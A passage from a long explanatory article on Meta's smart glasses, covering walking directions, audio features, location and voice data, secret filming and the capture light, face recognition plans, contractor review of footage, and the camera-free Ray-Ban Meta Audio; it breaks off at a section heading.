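The phone's location estimate is the most likely source of error. Under an open sky it is typically accurate to within about five metres, but tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals and can make it much less accurate. Meta advises wearers to check a route beforehand for narrow alleys, unusual intersections and places where "GPS might wobble". Delay should matter less. People walk at roughly 1.4 metres per second, so an instruction that plays two seconds late reaches the wearer about three metres further on, which is less than the usual location error. Location error and delay matter little for a warning given 100 metres before a turn, but they do matter when two alleys open off the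 street ten metres apart.

The start of a walk is also difficult because a satellite position shows where the phone is but not which way its owner is facing. The phone's compass is a poor guide to the owner's direction when the phone is lying sideways in a bag. After a few steps, software can work out the direction of travel from the change in position, but by then the wearer may have set off the wrong way. Glasses can help because they turn with the head. Meta says sensors in the Display track the wearer's movement and orientation, and keep the directions steady where the satellite position lags.

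It is unclear whether the glasses without a screen do the same. Vision Australia, which supports people who are blind or have low vision, mentions "inbuilt sensors" in its navigation guide to the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. But much of the guide repeats Meta's text about the Display almost word for word, so it is weak evidence about other models. A useful test would be to have several people walk the same route through a dense city centre with a Clubmaster, a Display and a phone, and count the wrong turns with each.

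### Spatial Audio, Mono Audio and Audio Balance

The two updates also changed how the glasses play sound, again without involving the camera. (v128 had one change for camera models as well, a stronger safeguard against tampering with the capture light.)

Spatial Audio, which came with v128, uses AI to make ordinary stereo sound seem to come from the space around the listener. The wearer has to switch it on in the audio settings. Pero, who had not yet heard Meta's version, was sceptical because such processing sometimes adds depth and sometimes makes music sound slightly worse. There is no reported link between Spatial Audio and the walking directions, and an instruction to turn left doesn't come from the left.

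Mono Audio and Audio Balance came with v129 and are meant for people who hear differently in each ear. Stereo recordings send some sounds mostly to one side, so a listener who is deaf in the right ear can miss a guitar or one of two voices in an interview. Mono Audio plays the same mix of both channels on each side. Audio Balance shifts the sound towards either ear in steps, which suits someone who can hear with both ears but less well with one. Both settings are in the accessibility part of the audio settings, according to Keverenge.

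Mono Audio removes the differences between left and right that Spatial Audio depends on. Audio Balance may be the more useful of the new settings for the walking directions, because it can move a quiet voice to the ear that hears it better.

### Location and speech instead of pictures

Walking directions don't use pictures, but they do need to track the wearer's location continuously. For the Display, Meta requires the owner to let the Meta AI app use the phone's precise location at all times. The other glasses use the same app and probably need the same permission, since the directions have to continue while the phone is locked in a pocket.

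Meta says on its help page for the Display that it may share the location with partners that provide navigation services. On a more general page, written before v128, Meta says that it uses location data from navigation to improve its products and fix faults, and that this data isn't associated with the owner's Meta account. This protects the owner somewhat, but a route that starts at the same house every morning and ends at the same office can identify a person without an account name.

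The spoken request also goes to Meta. Someone who would rather not give Meta their destination can use the older method, playing directions from a phone's map app through the glasses as Bluetooth speakers, but the map company then receives their location. All this applies to the Aviator too. Removing the camera doesn't reduce the location data the directions need.

### How far the example reaches

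Hall is right that the upgrade doesn't need the camera, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks smart glasses are useless without one. The point is weaker as evidence about the other features, because a phone in a pocket can supply the wearer's location but not the text of a menu.

A wearer can meet this limit even within a single walk. Meta and Vision Australia both say that when the wearer asks what is nearby, the camera recognises signs, shopfronts and landmarks, and the phone supplies the location. The table applies this to requests a wearer might make on the way to a café. The last column is an inference from what each answer needs.

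| Request | What the answer needs | Without a camera |
|---|---|---|
| "Take me to the nearest café" | Location and a map | Should work |
| "Repeat the last directions" | The current route | Should work |
| "What's nearby?" | Location and a map, plus a picture to recognise what is in view | Should work in part, from the map |
| "How far is that café?" | A way to tell which café the wearer means | Should work if the wearer names it |
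| "Which of these doors is number 12?" | A picture | Fails |

Requests for directions get harder to answer towards the end of the walk. A map and a location accurate to five metres can guide someone to the right stretch of pavement, but there may be three doors within that distance. A sighted wearer can read the sign, but a blind wearer with a Clubmaster has to ask a passer-by or take out the phone.

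Other aids for blind pedestrians need only the glasses' speakers. Vision Australia reports that the WeWalk Smart Cane 2, an electronic white cane, can connect to Ray-Ban Meta glasses and play its feedback through them. If Meta supports the cane on Ray-Ban Meta Audio, the wearer could hear both the route and the cane's feedback with their ears uncovered. They would still need another way to find the door.

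## Why do people object to camera glasses, and how well do Meta's safeguards work?

People object to camera glasses mainly because a wearer can film them without their knowledge. They also object to wearers posting the footage online, to the prospect of glasses that recognise faces, and to contractors watching private recordings. Meta's best-known safeguard, the capture light, addresses only the first of these concerns. In 2026 Meta made the light much harder to disable, but even a working light warns only people who see it and know what it means.

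### Filming people without their knowledge

In January 2026 the BBC reported that dozens of male influencers on TikTok and Instagram were using Ray-Ban Meta glasses to secretly film women while chatting them up. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg retells the case of Dilara, who was 21 and on her lunch break when a man started talking to her. She didn't know he was filming, and the video reached 1.3 million views on TikTok.

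Similar reports came from other countries. According to Mondaq, the University of San Francisco warned students in October 2025 about a man who approached women with "inappropriate dating questions" and reportedly filmed them with Meta glasses. *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (YAC News, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, police and prosecutors in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States had opened cases against men accused of secretly filming women and girls. YAC News is little known and an open case is not a conviction, but the BBC's findings alone show that more than one or two men have filmed women this way.

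Meta's main safeguard is the capture light, which blinks while the camera records. The light should be easiest to see in videos like these, where the man stands close to the woman and faces her. Either the men had disabled their lights, or the women missed the blinking or took it for something else, but it's unclear from the accounts which happened. Protection against tampering doesn't help someone who sees a working light but doesn't know what it means.

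### When the footage goes online

A man with Meta glasses filmed Toluwa Omitowoju without her knowledge. She found out when friends, and people she hadn't talked to in years, sent her the video. She estimated that it had "probably over 200,000 views" across all platforms, according to CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (August 2026). Another woman, whom the BBC called Alice, thought nothing of a conversation with a man in a London shopping centre. About 40,000 people watched a video of it, and she then became a victim of extortion, according to Digital Trends' *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real*.

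Meta owns Instagram and Facebook, so it can act against the videos as well as the filming. In July 2026, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, promised to "take the content down" when a video exploits or harasses people (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans*). By the end of August, Meta said it had removed thousands of posts, disabled accounts and blocked search terms such as "rizz" and "cold approach" (Tom's Guide, *Less pervert-y?*).

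These measures take effect after the filming, and they don't apply to TikTok, where Dilara's video spread. They could still reduce secret filming, because influencers film for an audience and have no reason to do it without one.

### Putting names to faces

A person in a stranger's video usually stays anonymous unless an acquaintance recognises them. Facial recognition software could identify them by comparing their face with a database of known people, possibly while they are still talking to the wearer.

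In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that this was already possible. Their software used video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a public face-search service and other online sources to find strangers' names and personal details. They did not release it. The glasses supplied only the images, which a phone could also have done, but it is hard to point a phone at a stranger's face without being asked why.

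Meta has also worked on face recognition of its own. The New York Times reported the plan in February 2026, and some readers resented that Meta seemed to present it as an accessibility feature, according to *Meta will ruin its smart glasses by being Meta*. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta drop it. They warned that stalkers and abusers could "silently identify strangers in public", according to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026).

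WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported on 4 June that the Meta AI app contained code for a feature named NameTag, which would identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer when it recognised someone. The app was already on more than 50 million phones. Meta had added core components as early as January while telling the public that it was still considering the idea, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). Meta deleted the code one day after WIRED's article appeared, which WIRED confirmed from the app's next version. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the feature exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

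Apart from NameTag, Meta had also licensed face recognition from Rank One, a Pentagon supplier, for a prototype. The licence covered up to 10 million facial templates, the numerical descriptions that software uses to compare faces. But face recognition for the glasses was never active for users, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*.

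Tests by Hamburg's data protection commissioner fit that account. The commissioner's staff took apart a 2023 Ray-Ban Meta and examined the app for a 53-page report dated 10 September 2026, which PPC Land (2026) summarises. They found empty database tables with names such as "face_group" and no sign of active face recognition. PPC Land adds that outside researchers had triggered the function by hand before Meta changed the software. That is compatible with WIRED's finding, since researchers being able to switch on the code does not mean that owners could use the feature.

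Meta currently says the glasses don't recognise faces, and Sunglass Hut's guide for shop staff, *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, gives customers the same answer. In a September interview for *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026), Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, said face recognition is "not something we're looking to do right now". The glasses already have the camera needed for face recognition, so Meta could add the feature later through a software update.

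### Contractors who watched private recordings

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation by Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told the reporters about recordings from Ray-Ban Meta glasses that showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. Some of the most intimate footage came from the wearers' own homes. One worker doubted that the people on screen knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). The workers labelled the recordings to teach Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses capture, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

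Photos and videos that wearers take for themselves stay private unless they share them. But to improve the product, contractors sometimes review material that goes to Meta AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). The footage in Nairobi came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026).

A wearer who has opted in may not have intended every recording. UploadVR points to an update that let the assistant take a picture whenever a question seemed to need one. If the glasses mistake another sound for "Hey Meta", they can take a picture that nobody asked for. The Hamburg investigators found that these false starts were rare and that the software usually detected them and stopped. But with millions of pairs in use, even rare errors produce many unintended pictures.

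Meta took two months to answer the newspapers and then referred them to its terms of use and privacy policy, according to Straight Arrow News' *You’re not the only one seeing what you record*. Under those terms, Meta keeps voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's consent, but the assistant always processes speech, text and images to work, and users can't turn that off, as The Decoder notes. Meta also says it filters material before review to protect privacy and remove identifying details, but the workers' descriptions suggest that the filter often failed.

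Legal and political action followed within weeks:

- In March, users filed a federal lawsuit in the United States. The complaint describes private activities "that no reasonable consumer would ever expect a stranger to watch".
- Regulators in the UK and Kenya opened investigations.
- Members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission about the transfer of Europeans' footage to Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*.

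Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Meta said it did so because Sama did not meet its standards. On 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Ending one contract doesn't end human review or help the people in the recordings. Although the wearer can read Meta's terms, a partner who walks into view has not agreed to anything.

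### The backlash of summer 2026

The nickname "pervert glasses" spread on social media in 2026, and some users urged each other to keep repeating it so that it would catch on, as Futurism's *Mark's Pervert Glasses* shows. Criticism grew after Meta released its cheaper own-brand glasses in June and WIRED reported on NameTag, according to Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*. One of the five former enthusiasts Engadget interviewed now compared the glasses to "a fancy paper weight". An activist group in London altered a bus-stop advertisement for the glasses featuring Kylie Jenner, MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* reports.

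Google's camera glasses, Google Glass, met similar hostility about twelve years earlier, and people called their wearers "glassholes". Google Glass remained rare, but Meta sold 7 million pairs of glasses in 2025, according to The Week's *Smart glasses*.

Courts were among the first institutions to ban the glasses. Early in 2026 a Los Angeles judge rebuked members of Mark Zuckerberg's team for wearing them in the courtroom, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. From 30 March, Philadelphia's courts banned eyewear that can record video and audio, even with prescription lenses, to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 20 July New York became the first state with such a ban, according to *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* (Andrus, 2026). Visitors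 must hand over their smart glasses at the door, and the rule applies to lawyers and court employees too. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026), the text of the rule, covers eyewear with either a microphone or a camera, so the ban applies to both the Clubmaster and the Aviator.

A range of other organizations banned or restricted the glasses. In July the British company Monopoly Events, which runs Comic-Con conventions, barred visitors from bringing Meta glasses or similar recording gadgets after complaints from guests, including celebrities, according to Sataua. In August the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly allowed no exceptions to its ban, even for prescription pairs, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). *Meta smart glasses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cinemas, some American schools and the US immigration agency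 ICE also restricted the glasses.

Not every ban reflects a backlash against Meta. Constantin points out that the cinema rule dates from 2014 and was presumably a response to Google Glass and film piracy. But Parvez (2026) reported in *Some places have already banned AI glasses* that the list of bans was still growing in mid-November. Tom's Guide's *UK weighs ban on Meta Ray-Bans and other smart glasses* reported that the UK was considering a ban that month because of secret filming.

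### How the capture light is meant to work

The capture light is a white LED on the front of every pair of Meta's camera glasses. It blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video, and the wearer can't switch it off. Meta (2026) says it chose white after testing several options for visibility, and made the light bright enough to see in daylight. The company rejected a loud shutter sound as impractical at a distance, so only the wearer hears one.

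In September 2021, soon after Ray-Ban Stories went on sale, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities asked Facebook (now Meta) to demonstrate that the warning light was effective and to run a public information campaign. They had seen no evidence of comprehensive field testing. Carleton University also mentions European criticism of the light's small size.

The question was still open in June 2026, when a survey of regulators' positions, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), again noted a lack of comprehensive field tests. Around the end of August, Meta did begin a campaign on social media and billboards to explain what the light means, which resembles one of the requests made almost five years earlier, in 2021.

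### What the 2026 updates changed

Some wearers disabled the light, and others offered to do it for money. Meta's terms of service forbid tampering with the glasses, as Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* points out, but that does little to stop someone who wants to film in secret. Meta therefore took three steps to make the camera depend on the light.

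| Introduced | What makes the camera stop |
|---|---|
| Meta's second generation of glasses, apparently the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta | Something blocks the light before recording starts |
| Summer 2026, announced on 7 July | The glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light |
| Late August 2026 | Someone covers the light while a recording is under way |

Himel announced the last change on 27 August, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED*. It appears to be the safeguard in v128, the update that also brought the walking directions, because the dates match and Keverenge lists additional measures in v128 that stop the camera if someone interferes with the light.

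Meta also removes ads for tampering services from its platforms and says it takes legal action against the sellers. The company told CBS News that some of these businesses have closed because the camera no longer works after tampering (*Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*).

With the updates, Meta disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs. Himel estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1% of all glasses sold, which would be fewer than 7,000 of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025. The estimate counts only tampering that Meta can detect, and Himel expects people to keep finding "new ways to get around the safeguards". The Hamburg investigators defeated the light on the glasses they tested. The August update closes one of the gaps they described, but it is unclear whether it closes the rest.

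The low figure also doesn't measure how often people film others secretly. If a man films a woman with his light working normally and she doesn't notice it, Meta's statistics won't include him.

If Meta releases a type of glasses it is now testing, an unlit light may no longer mean that the camera is off. In July the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would take a photo every few seconds and listen continuously so the wearer could later ask about what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off during this recording, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Under the plan, which could still change, neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw footage. Meta doesn't comment on prototypes.

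### Do people notice the light?

The best recent evidence comes from Hamburg, where investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, it was useful only to people who stood close to the wearer and looked straight at the frame. Gen 2 did somewhat better than the 2023 model during video, because its light switches between off and bright rather than between dim and bright. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, also warns in *Smart glasses* that lighting and viewing angle can make such a light hard to see. Meta says people can see the light in the daytime, which may be true at some distances and angles, but its July post gives no test results.

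The light also doesn't come on every time the camera takes a picture. The Hamburg investigators found that on Gen 2 it stays dark when the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings. On the 2023 model it glows only dimly. This is consistent with what Meta promises, which is a signal when the wearer captures something "for your gallery". Pictures taken for the assistant don't go there. So a wearer can face a stranger and ask "what am I looking at?", and the glasses can send a picture to Meta's servers without a warning that the stranger could see.

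According to virtual.reality.news, the Cognitive Privacy Project found that most people miss the recording light or mistake it for a Bluetooth indicator. The site gives no sample size or description of the method, so this is weak evidence, although it would explain why women in the videos suspected nothing.

Meta says people already know lights like the one on its glasses from laptop cameras. But in a 2015 laboratory study by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, only 45 percent of participants who were working on the computer noticed its webcam light come on. Among those doing a task on paper in front of it, 5 percent did. These figures may not transfer to glasses, because a face is more likely to hold someone's attention than the top edge of a screen, but they show that people can miss a light directly in front of them when they are busy with something else, such as a conversation.

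France's data protection authority, CNIL, surveyed a representative sample of 2,128 adults online in January 2026, and 67 percent considered smart glasses a risk to privacy, according to its *Smart glasses* (2026). Respondents also expressed distrust, unease and annoyance. The survey predates most of the year's publicity, so the share may be higher now. *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* describes a 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians, in which owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-owners feared privacy breaches and social disruption. Because the risk falls mostly on people who don't benefit from the glasses, owners' satisfaction doesn't resolve the objection.

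Camera glasses could also warn bystanders by broadcasting a signal. The G7 document mentions an earlier proposal that very small devices should do this, and a bystander's phone could presumably pick up the signal. Someone has already made a phone app that tries to detect smart glasses, according to Straight Arrow News. A broadcast signal could help blind bystanders, who can't see the capture light, but it would reveal little about whether the camera was on unless the makers designed it to.

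### Are the glasses any worse than a phone?

Meta argues that its glasses give bystanders more warning than phones do, because phones and action cameras have no recording light. They do lack the light, but someone filming with a phone normally has to take it out, hold it up and point it, which also warns bystanders. CNIL makes this point, and so does Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who told Sataua that people nearby can't tell whether the glasses are recording "unless you're literally in front of them".

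How the glasses compare with a phone depends on the situation. The table shows what a bystander could notice in four situations. The entries for the glasses are based mainly on the Hamburg tests, and those for the phone on common experience.

| Situation | Phone | Meta's camera glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Filming across a sunny square | A raised phone, visible from some way off | A light that is practically invisible |
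| Filming during a two-minute conversation | A phone pointing at the other person throughout | A blinking light, visible from close up to someone who looks for it |
| Asking an AI assistant about a person in view | A raised phone | No light on Gen 2, a dim one on the 2023 model |
| Filming with a hidden or lowered camera | Often nothing | A blinking light, and a camera that should stop if someone blocks it |

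Meta's argument is strongest in the last row. A person can record secretly with a phone by holding it low and pretending to read, or by leaving it on a table, and no light shows that it is recording. The glasses also film what the wearer faces, which makes some kinds of voyeurism more awkward than with a phone.

The documented cases mostly belong in the second row. The influencers wanted a woman's natural reaction at close range, from the viewpoint of the man talking to her. He could hardly have filmed that with a phone without her knowledge, because he would have had to hold it between their faces. For this kind of filming, the glasses are worse for privacy than a phone, and the recording light doesn't compensate because many people don't know about it.

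Phones sold in Japan and South Korea generally do signal that they're taking a photo, with a shutter sound that the owner can't turn off. The sound was a response to secret photography. Meta may be right that a sound from the glasses wouldn't carry far, but it would carry across a café table, where most of these conversations take place.

### A warning is not permission

Even if everyone noticed the light, wearers in Europe would still face a legal problem. CNIL considers indicator lights insufficient because of their limited range. It expects wearers to respect the privacy of anyone whose image or voice they may capture and, where appropriate, to get their consent. In France, recording someone's image in a private place without consent can bring a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

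The Hamburg commissioner goes further and treats the wearer as well as Meta as responsible under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law exempts purely personal activities, such as a grandparent filming a birthday party, but the commissioner doubts that this covers someone who wears the glasses on a train and has an AI assistant analyse strangers. For consent to be valid, the wearer would have to tell people before recording, for instance by announcing it aloud. If the material can also be used to train Meta's AI, the commissioner holds Meta and the wearer jointly responsible and finds no realistic legal basis for including bystanders.

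This is one regulator's reading, not a court judgment. In August, other authorities were working towards a common position, according to *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* (Brandstätter and Howse, 2026). CNIL (2026) announced that the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, adopted a statement on smart glasses and published its report in the autumn.

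CNIL advises wearers to tell people nearby when they use the glasses, turn them off wherever they would have to turn off a phone, and ask before posting images of recognisable people. All of this depends on the wearer's goodwill, which the women in the pick-up videos couldn't rely on.

### The benefits on the other side

Most owners use the glasses to take hands-free photos, listen to music, make calls or ask the assistant for help. A parent, for example, can film a child's first steps without watching them through a phone screen. The complaints concern the minority who film strangers for social media.

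The case for the camera is strongest for blind and low-vision people. Meta is donating 130,000 pairs to legally blind US veterans, according to Capelouto, and 15,000 to visually impaired adults in Ireland, according to PPC Land. Even the Hamburg commissioner accepts that a blind wearer's need to navigate or identify objects may outweigh a bystander's interest, though only case by case, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes the wearer recognisable.

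The Irish Times (2026) replies that most buyers don't need this kind of aid. That is a fair answer to anyone who defends all camera glasses by pointing to blind users, but it doesn't support a total ban, which would also take the glasses from the people who gain most. Keri Gray, a disability advocate who once advised Meta's hardware division, has noticed more blind people using the glasses but still wants regulation, with some places and moments off limits. Rules for particular places fit that view better than a general ban, provided they accommodate people who depend on the camera.

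### What Gen 3 and the Aviator changed

Gen 3 did little to answer these objections. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* says the changes are mostly cosmetic and the privacy controls are unchanged. The Aviator has a camera and a capture light like the other Gen 3 frames. TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Ray-Ban Gen 3* mentions added protection against people who disable or hide the light, but that probably refers to the summer's software updates, which older models such as the Gen 2 Wayfarer also received.

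No one has published a test of the light on Gen 3, so it is safest to assume that it has the same weaknesses in sunlight as the Gen 2 light and may also stay dark during visual requests.

The controls in the Meta AI app protect the wearer more than anyone else. Since spring 2026 the app has had a button that deletes all chats with the assistant, but the Hamburg investigators found that the same requests remain in a separate voice log, which the owner has to clear in another menu. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings prevents new ones from being stored but doesn't delete old ones. Bystanders have no delete button and usually can't know that there is anything to delete.

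The Aviator may make Meta's glasses harder to spot. People who follow the news have learned to be wary of thick black Wayfarers, but the teardrop Aviator is among the most familiar sunglasses in the world, and most pairs contain no electronics. Bystanders can judge only by the shape of the frame unless the light is blinking and they are close enough to see it.

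## Does removing the camera answer the objections?

Removing the camera answers the objections about pictures, but only when the wearer has chosen Ray-Ban Meta Audio over a pair with a camera. The glasses still have microphones, Meta still keeps recordings of requests to the assistant, and a stranger may not be able to tell which model someone is wearing.

### What the missing camera removes

If the man who approached Dilara on her lunch break had worn a Clubmaster, the glasses could not have filmed her. He would have had to hold up a phone, and she would probably have noticed.

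The Clubmaster also can't take the pictures that camera glasses send to the assistant. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the capture light stays off for those pictures on newer models because people might stop noticing a light that blinks all the time. Meta promised to protect bystanders in other ways, such as removing key identifying information. People near a Clubmaster don't have to rely on that promise, because the glasses don't take pictures.

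Face recognition shows the difference most clearly, because a software update could add it to glasses with a camera but not to a Clubmaster, which has none. Software can also identify people by their voices, but the NameTag code that WIRED found was for recognising faces.

| Objection | With Ray-Ban Meta Audio | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secret filming | The glasses can't film | The wearer could record sound on a phone |
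| Videos posted online | The glasses supply no video | A sound clip could still spread |
| Naming strangers from their faces | The glasses supply no image of a face | The wearer could look up a name they overhear |
| Contractors watching private footage | The glasses supply no footage | Reviewers may listen to voice recordings |
| Pictures for the assistant without a clear warning | The glasses take no pictures | Requests can include other people's speech |

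The middle column is about the glasses and not the wearer, who normally carries a phone with a camera.

### How many microphones, and when they listen

Meta and EssilorLuxottica's launch release on 24matins does not list the number of microphones in Ray-Ban Meta Audio. The glasses probably have several, as the camera models do, because separating the wearer's voice from background noise is much easier with more than one.

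TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) says the assistant starts listening only when the wearer says "Hey Meta" or presses the action button. But a microphone must already be on for the glasses to detect "Hey Meta." If the article is right, Audio also has an action button, which other launch coverage left open.

Some commands don't need "Hey Meta". Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which covers voice recordings in the United States, lists "pause music" while music is playing and "play message" after the glasses have announced a message. Speech can also be sent to Meta when the assistant activates by mistake. Meta wrote the notice before it announced Audio, but the notice covers the assistant on "Ray-Ban | Meta" glasses, so its terms probably apply to Audio too.

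### Can the glasses record a conversation?

Meta has not advertised a feature for recording long conversations on Ray-Ban Meta Audio, and the launch coverage neither mentions one nor rules one out. *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* (Kashif, 2026) describes the microphone as mainly for calls and for talking to Muse. Because the glasses already have microphones, Meta could add a recording feature through an update.

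A determined wearer doesn't have to wait for that, because the glasses work as a Bluetooth headset and some phone recording apps accept a headset as their microphone. The wearer could also phone someone and leave the call open so that the other person hears the room.

Neither method adds much to what a phone can do. A phone in a shirt pocket or face down on a table can record a conversation secretly, and it may record the other person more clearly, since headset microphones usually pick up the wearer's voice best. Glasses are better than a phone for secret filming because of their viewpoint, but that doesn't help with sound. Camera glasses are also better equipped to record sound than a Clubmaster, because every video they take includes it.

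Some features use other people's speech even when no one intends to record it. Live translation, if it works on Audio as expected, has to process everything the other speaker says. Conversation Focus amplifies a voice in front of the wearer, so a wearer facing the next table might be able to follow a conversation that noise would otherwise drown out. The people at that table might still object, even though nothing is recorded.

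### Does anything warn the people nearby?

Heaney (2026) reports in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio Drops The Camera For A Lighter, Socially Acceptable Design* that the Burbank has no capture light. Meta doesn't say whether the glasses use any other light or sound to alert bystanders when the microphones are sending speech to the assistant. The spoken "Hey Meta" gives some warning to anyone close enough to hear it, but a button press or an accidental activation gives none.

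Camera glasses have the same gap. The capture light signals photos and videos, and *Bystander Privacy* doesn't mention microphones. A light for listening would also have the problem Meta describes for pictures, since it would come on for every request and people might learn to ignore it. But it could stay off while the glasses only wait for "Hey Meta", so bystanders would learn more from it than they can now.

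### What Meta keeps from a request

Suppose a wearer in Chicago asks, "Hey Meta, when does the pharmacy close?" while a friend beside them is mentioning a test result. Under Meta's American terms, the recording of a request includes any background sound, so it can include the friend's words.

Meta transcribes the recording to answer. By default, it stores the recording and transcript for up to a year to improve its products and train its speech technology. Software and people Meta calls "trained reviewers" process the material. The reviewers check, for example, whether the glasses played the right song.

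Meta changes the pitch of the voices before reviewers listen. That makes a speaker harder to recognise but doesn't hide what they say. If the friend mentions a name, an employer and a diagnosis, a reviewer could still work out who is speaking.

Meta deletes the recording of a false start within 90 days of detecting it. The weak point is detection, because a false start that Meta's systems miss presumably counts as an ordinary request, which Meta can keep for a year.

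The wearer can listen to the recordings and delete them in the Meta AI app, under "Voice activity log" in the glasses' privacy settings. Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* explains that the wearer can also download them. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* warns that owners will probably be surprised by how many they find, even if they rarely use the assistant. The friend can only ask the wearer to delete a recording.

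### The 2025 change and what came later

Until spring 2025, American owners could use the assistant without letting Meta store their voice recordings. Meta then removed that option and told owners by email, as MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reported. Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* dates the new terms to 29 April and says "help improve Meta's products" most likely means AI training. The July 2025 notice keeps this rule.

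An American owner who doesn't want Meta to keep any recordings can therefore delete each one afterwards or avoid the assistant, which would make the $349 Clubmaster essentially a Bluetooth headset. Turning off "Hey Meta" should prevent most accidental activations, but a request made with a button would still go to Meta.

Owners in the EU can refuse storage of their voice data, according to Engadget, which is consistent with what the Hamburg commissioner found. The Indian version of Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) describes separate settings for recordings and transcripts. Meta stores an Indian owner's recordings only if the owner agrees, and stores transcripts unless the owner objects. If both settings are off, Meta deletes the material immediately after processing it, reviewers don't hear it, and voice control still works. The glasses can therefore understand commands without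 storage, and American owners lack the choice because Meta decided not to offer it to them.

In September 2026 Meta announced a new way to opt out of AI training. According to the headline of Engadget's report, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026), the opt-out covers only visual data from the glasses. It helps Aviator owners whose requests include pictures, but not Clubmaster owners, whose glasses have no camera and so produce no visual data.

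### How Private Processing works

Private Processing could do more for voice. Meta (2025) built it for WhatsApp, whose messages are encrypted so that Meta can't read them. An AI model normally needs readable text, so a WhatsApp user who wants a summary of a long chat would have to give up some of that protection. To avoid this, Meta runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to see into.

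A request in the WhatsApp version passes through these steps:

1. The app asks for proof of which software the sealed part is running. The server's processor signs that proof, a step called attestation, and the app breaks off if the software isn't an approved version.
2. The app encrypts the request so that only the sealed part can open it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta.
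3. The sealed part decrypts the request, and the AI model composes an answer there. Meta's staff and its other software should see only encrypted data.
4. The sealed part encrypts the answer and sends it back, and the app decrypts it for the user.

The first step matters most because without it, the user would have to trust Meta's claim that the server runs the private software and not a version that keeps copies. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta's technical paper on the system, covers attestation and the checks around it at length.

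Such systems are hard to build correctly. The security company Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp version and found 28 problems. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that eight were serious enough to let attackers get around the privacy guarantees, and explains the repairs. An outside audit that leads to repairs is a good sign, but this one did not cover the glasses.

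### Has it reached the glasses?

In September 2026 Meta and EssilorLuxottica promised Private Processing for their AI glasses "later in the year". It is unclear whether it has launched since. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the plan as protecting personal data during tasks and in storage. Protecting stored data will probably be harder, because an agent such as Muse has to keep information between conversations, while the WhatsApp system can discard a chat once it has summarised it.

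If the protection covers ordinary voice requests, the friend in Chicago would benefit too. The glasses would pick up just as much as before, and the remark about the test result would still reach Meta's servers, but no reviewer could listen to it.

This would conflict with the current American terms, under which Meta stores recordings and lets people review them. Meta can't let anyone review a recording it can't open. Either the terms will change for the requests that Private Processing covers, or Private Processing will cover only some requests, perhaps just the tasks that Muse carries out. A revised voice notice would be better evidence of which is true than a launch announcement.

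### One café conversation under three laws

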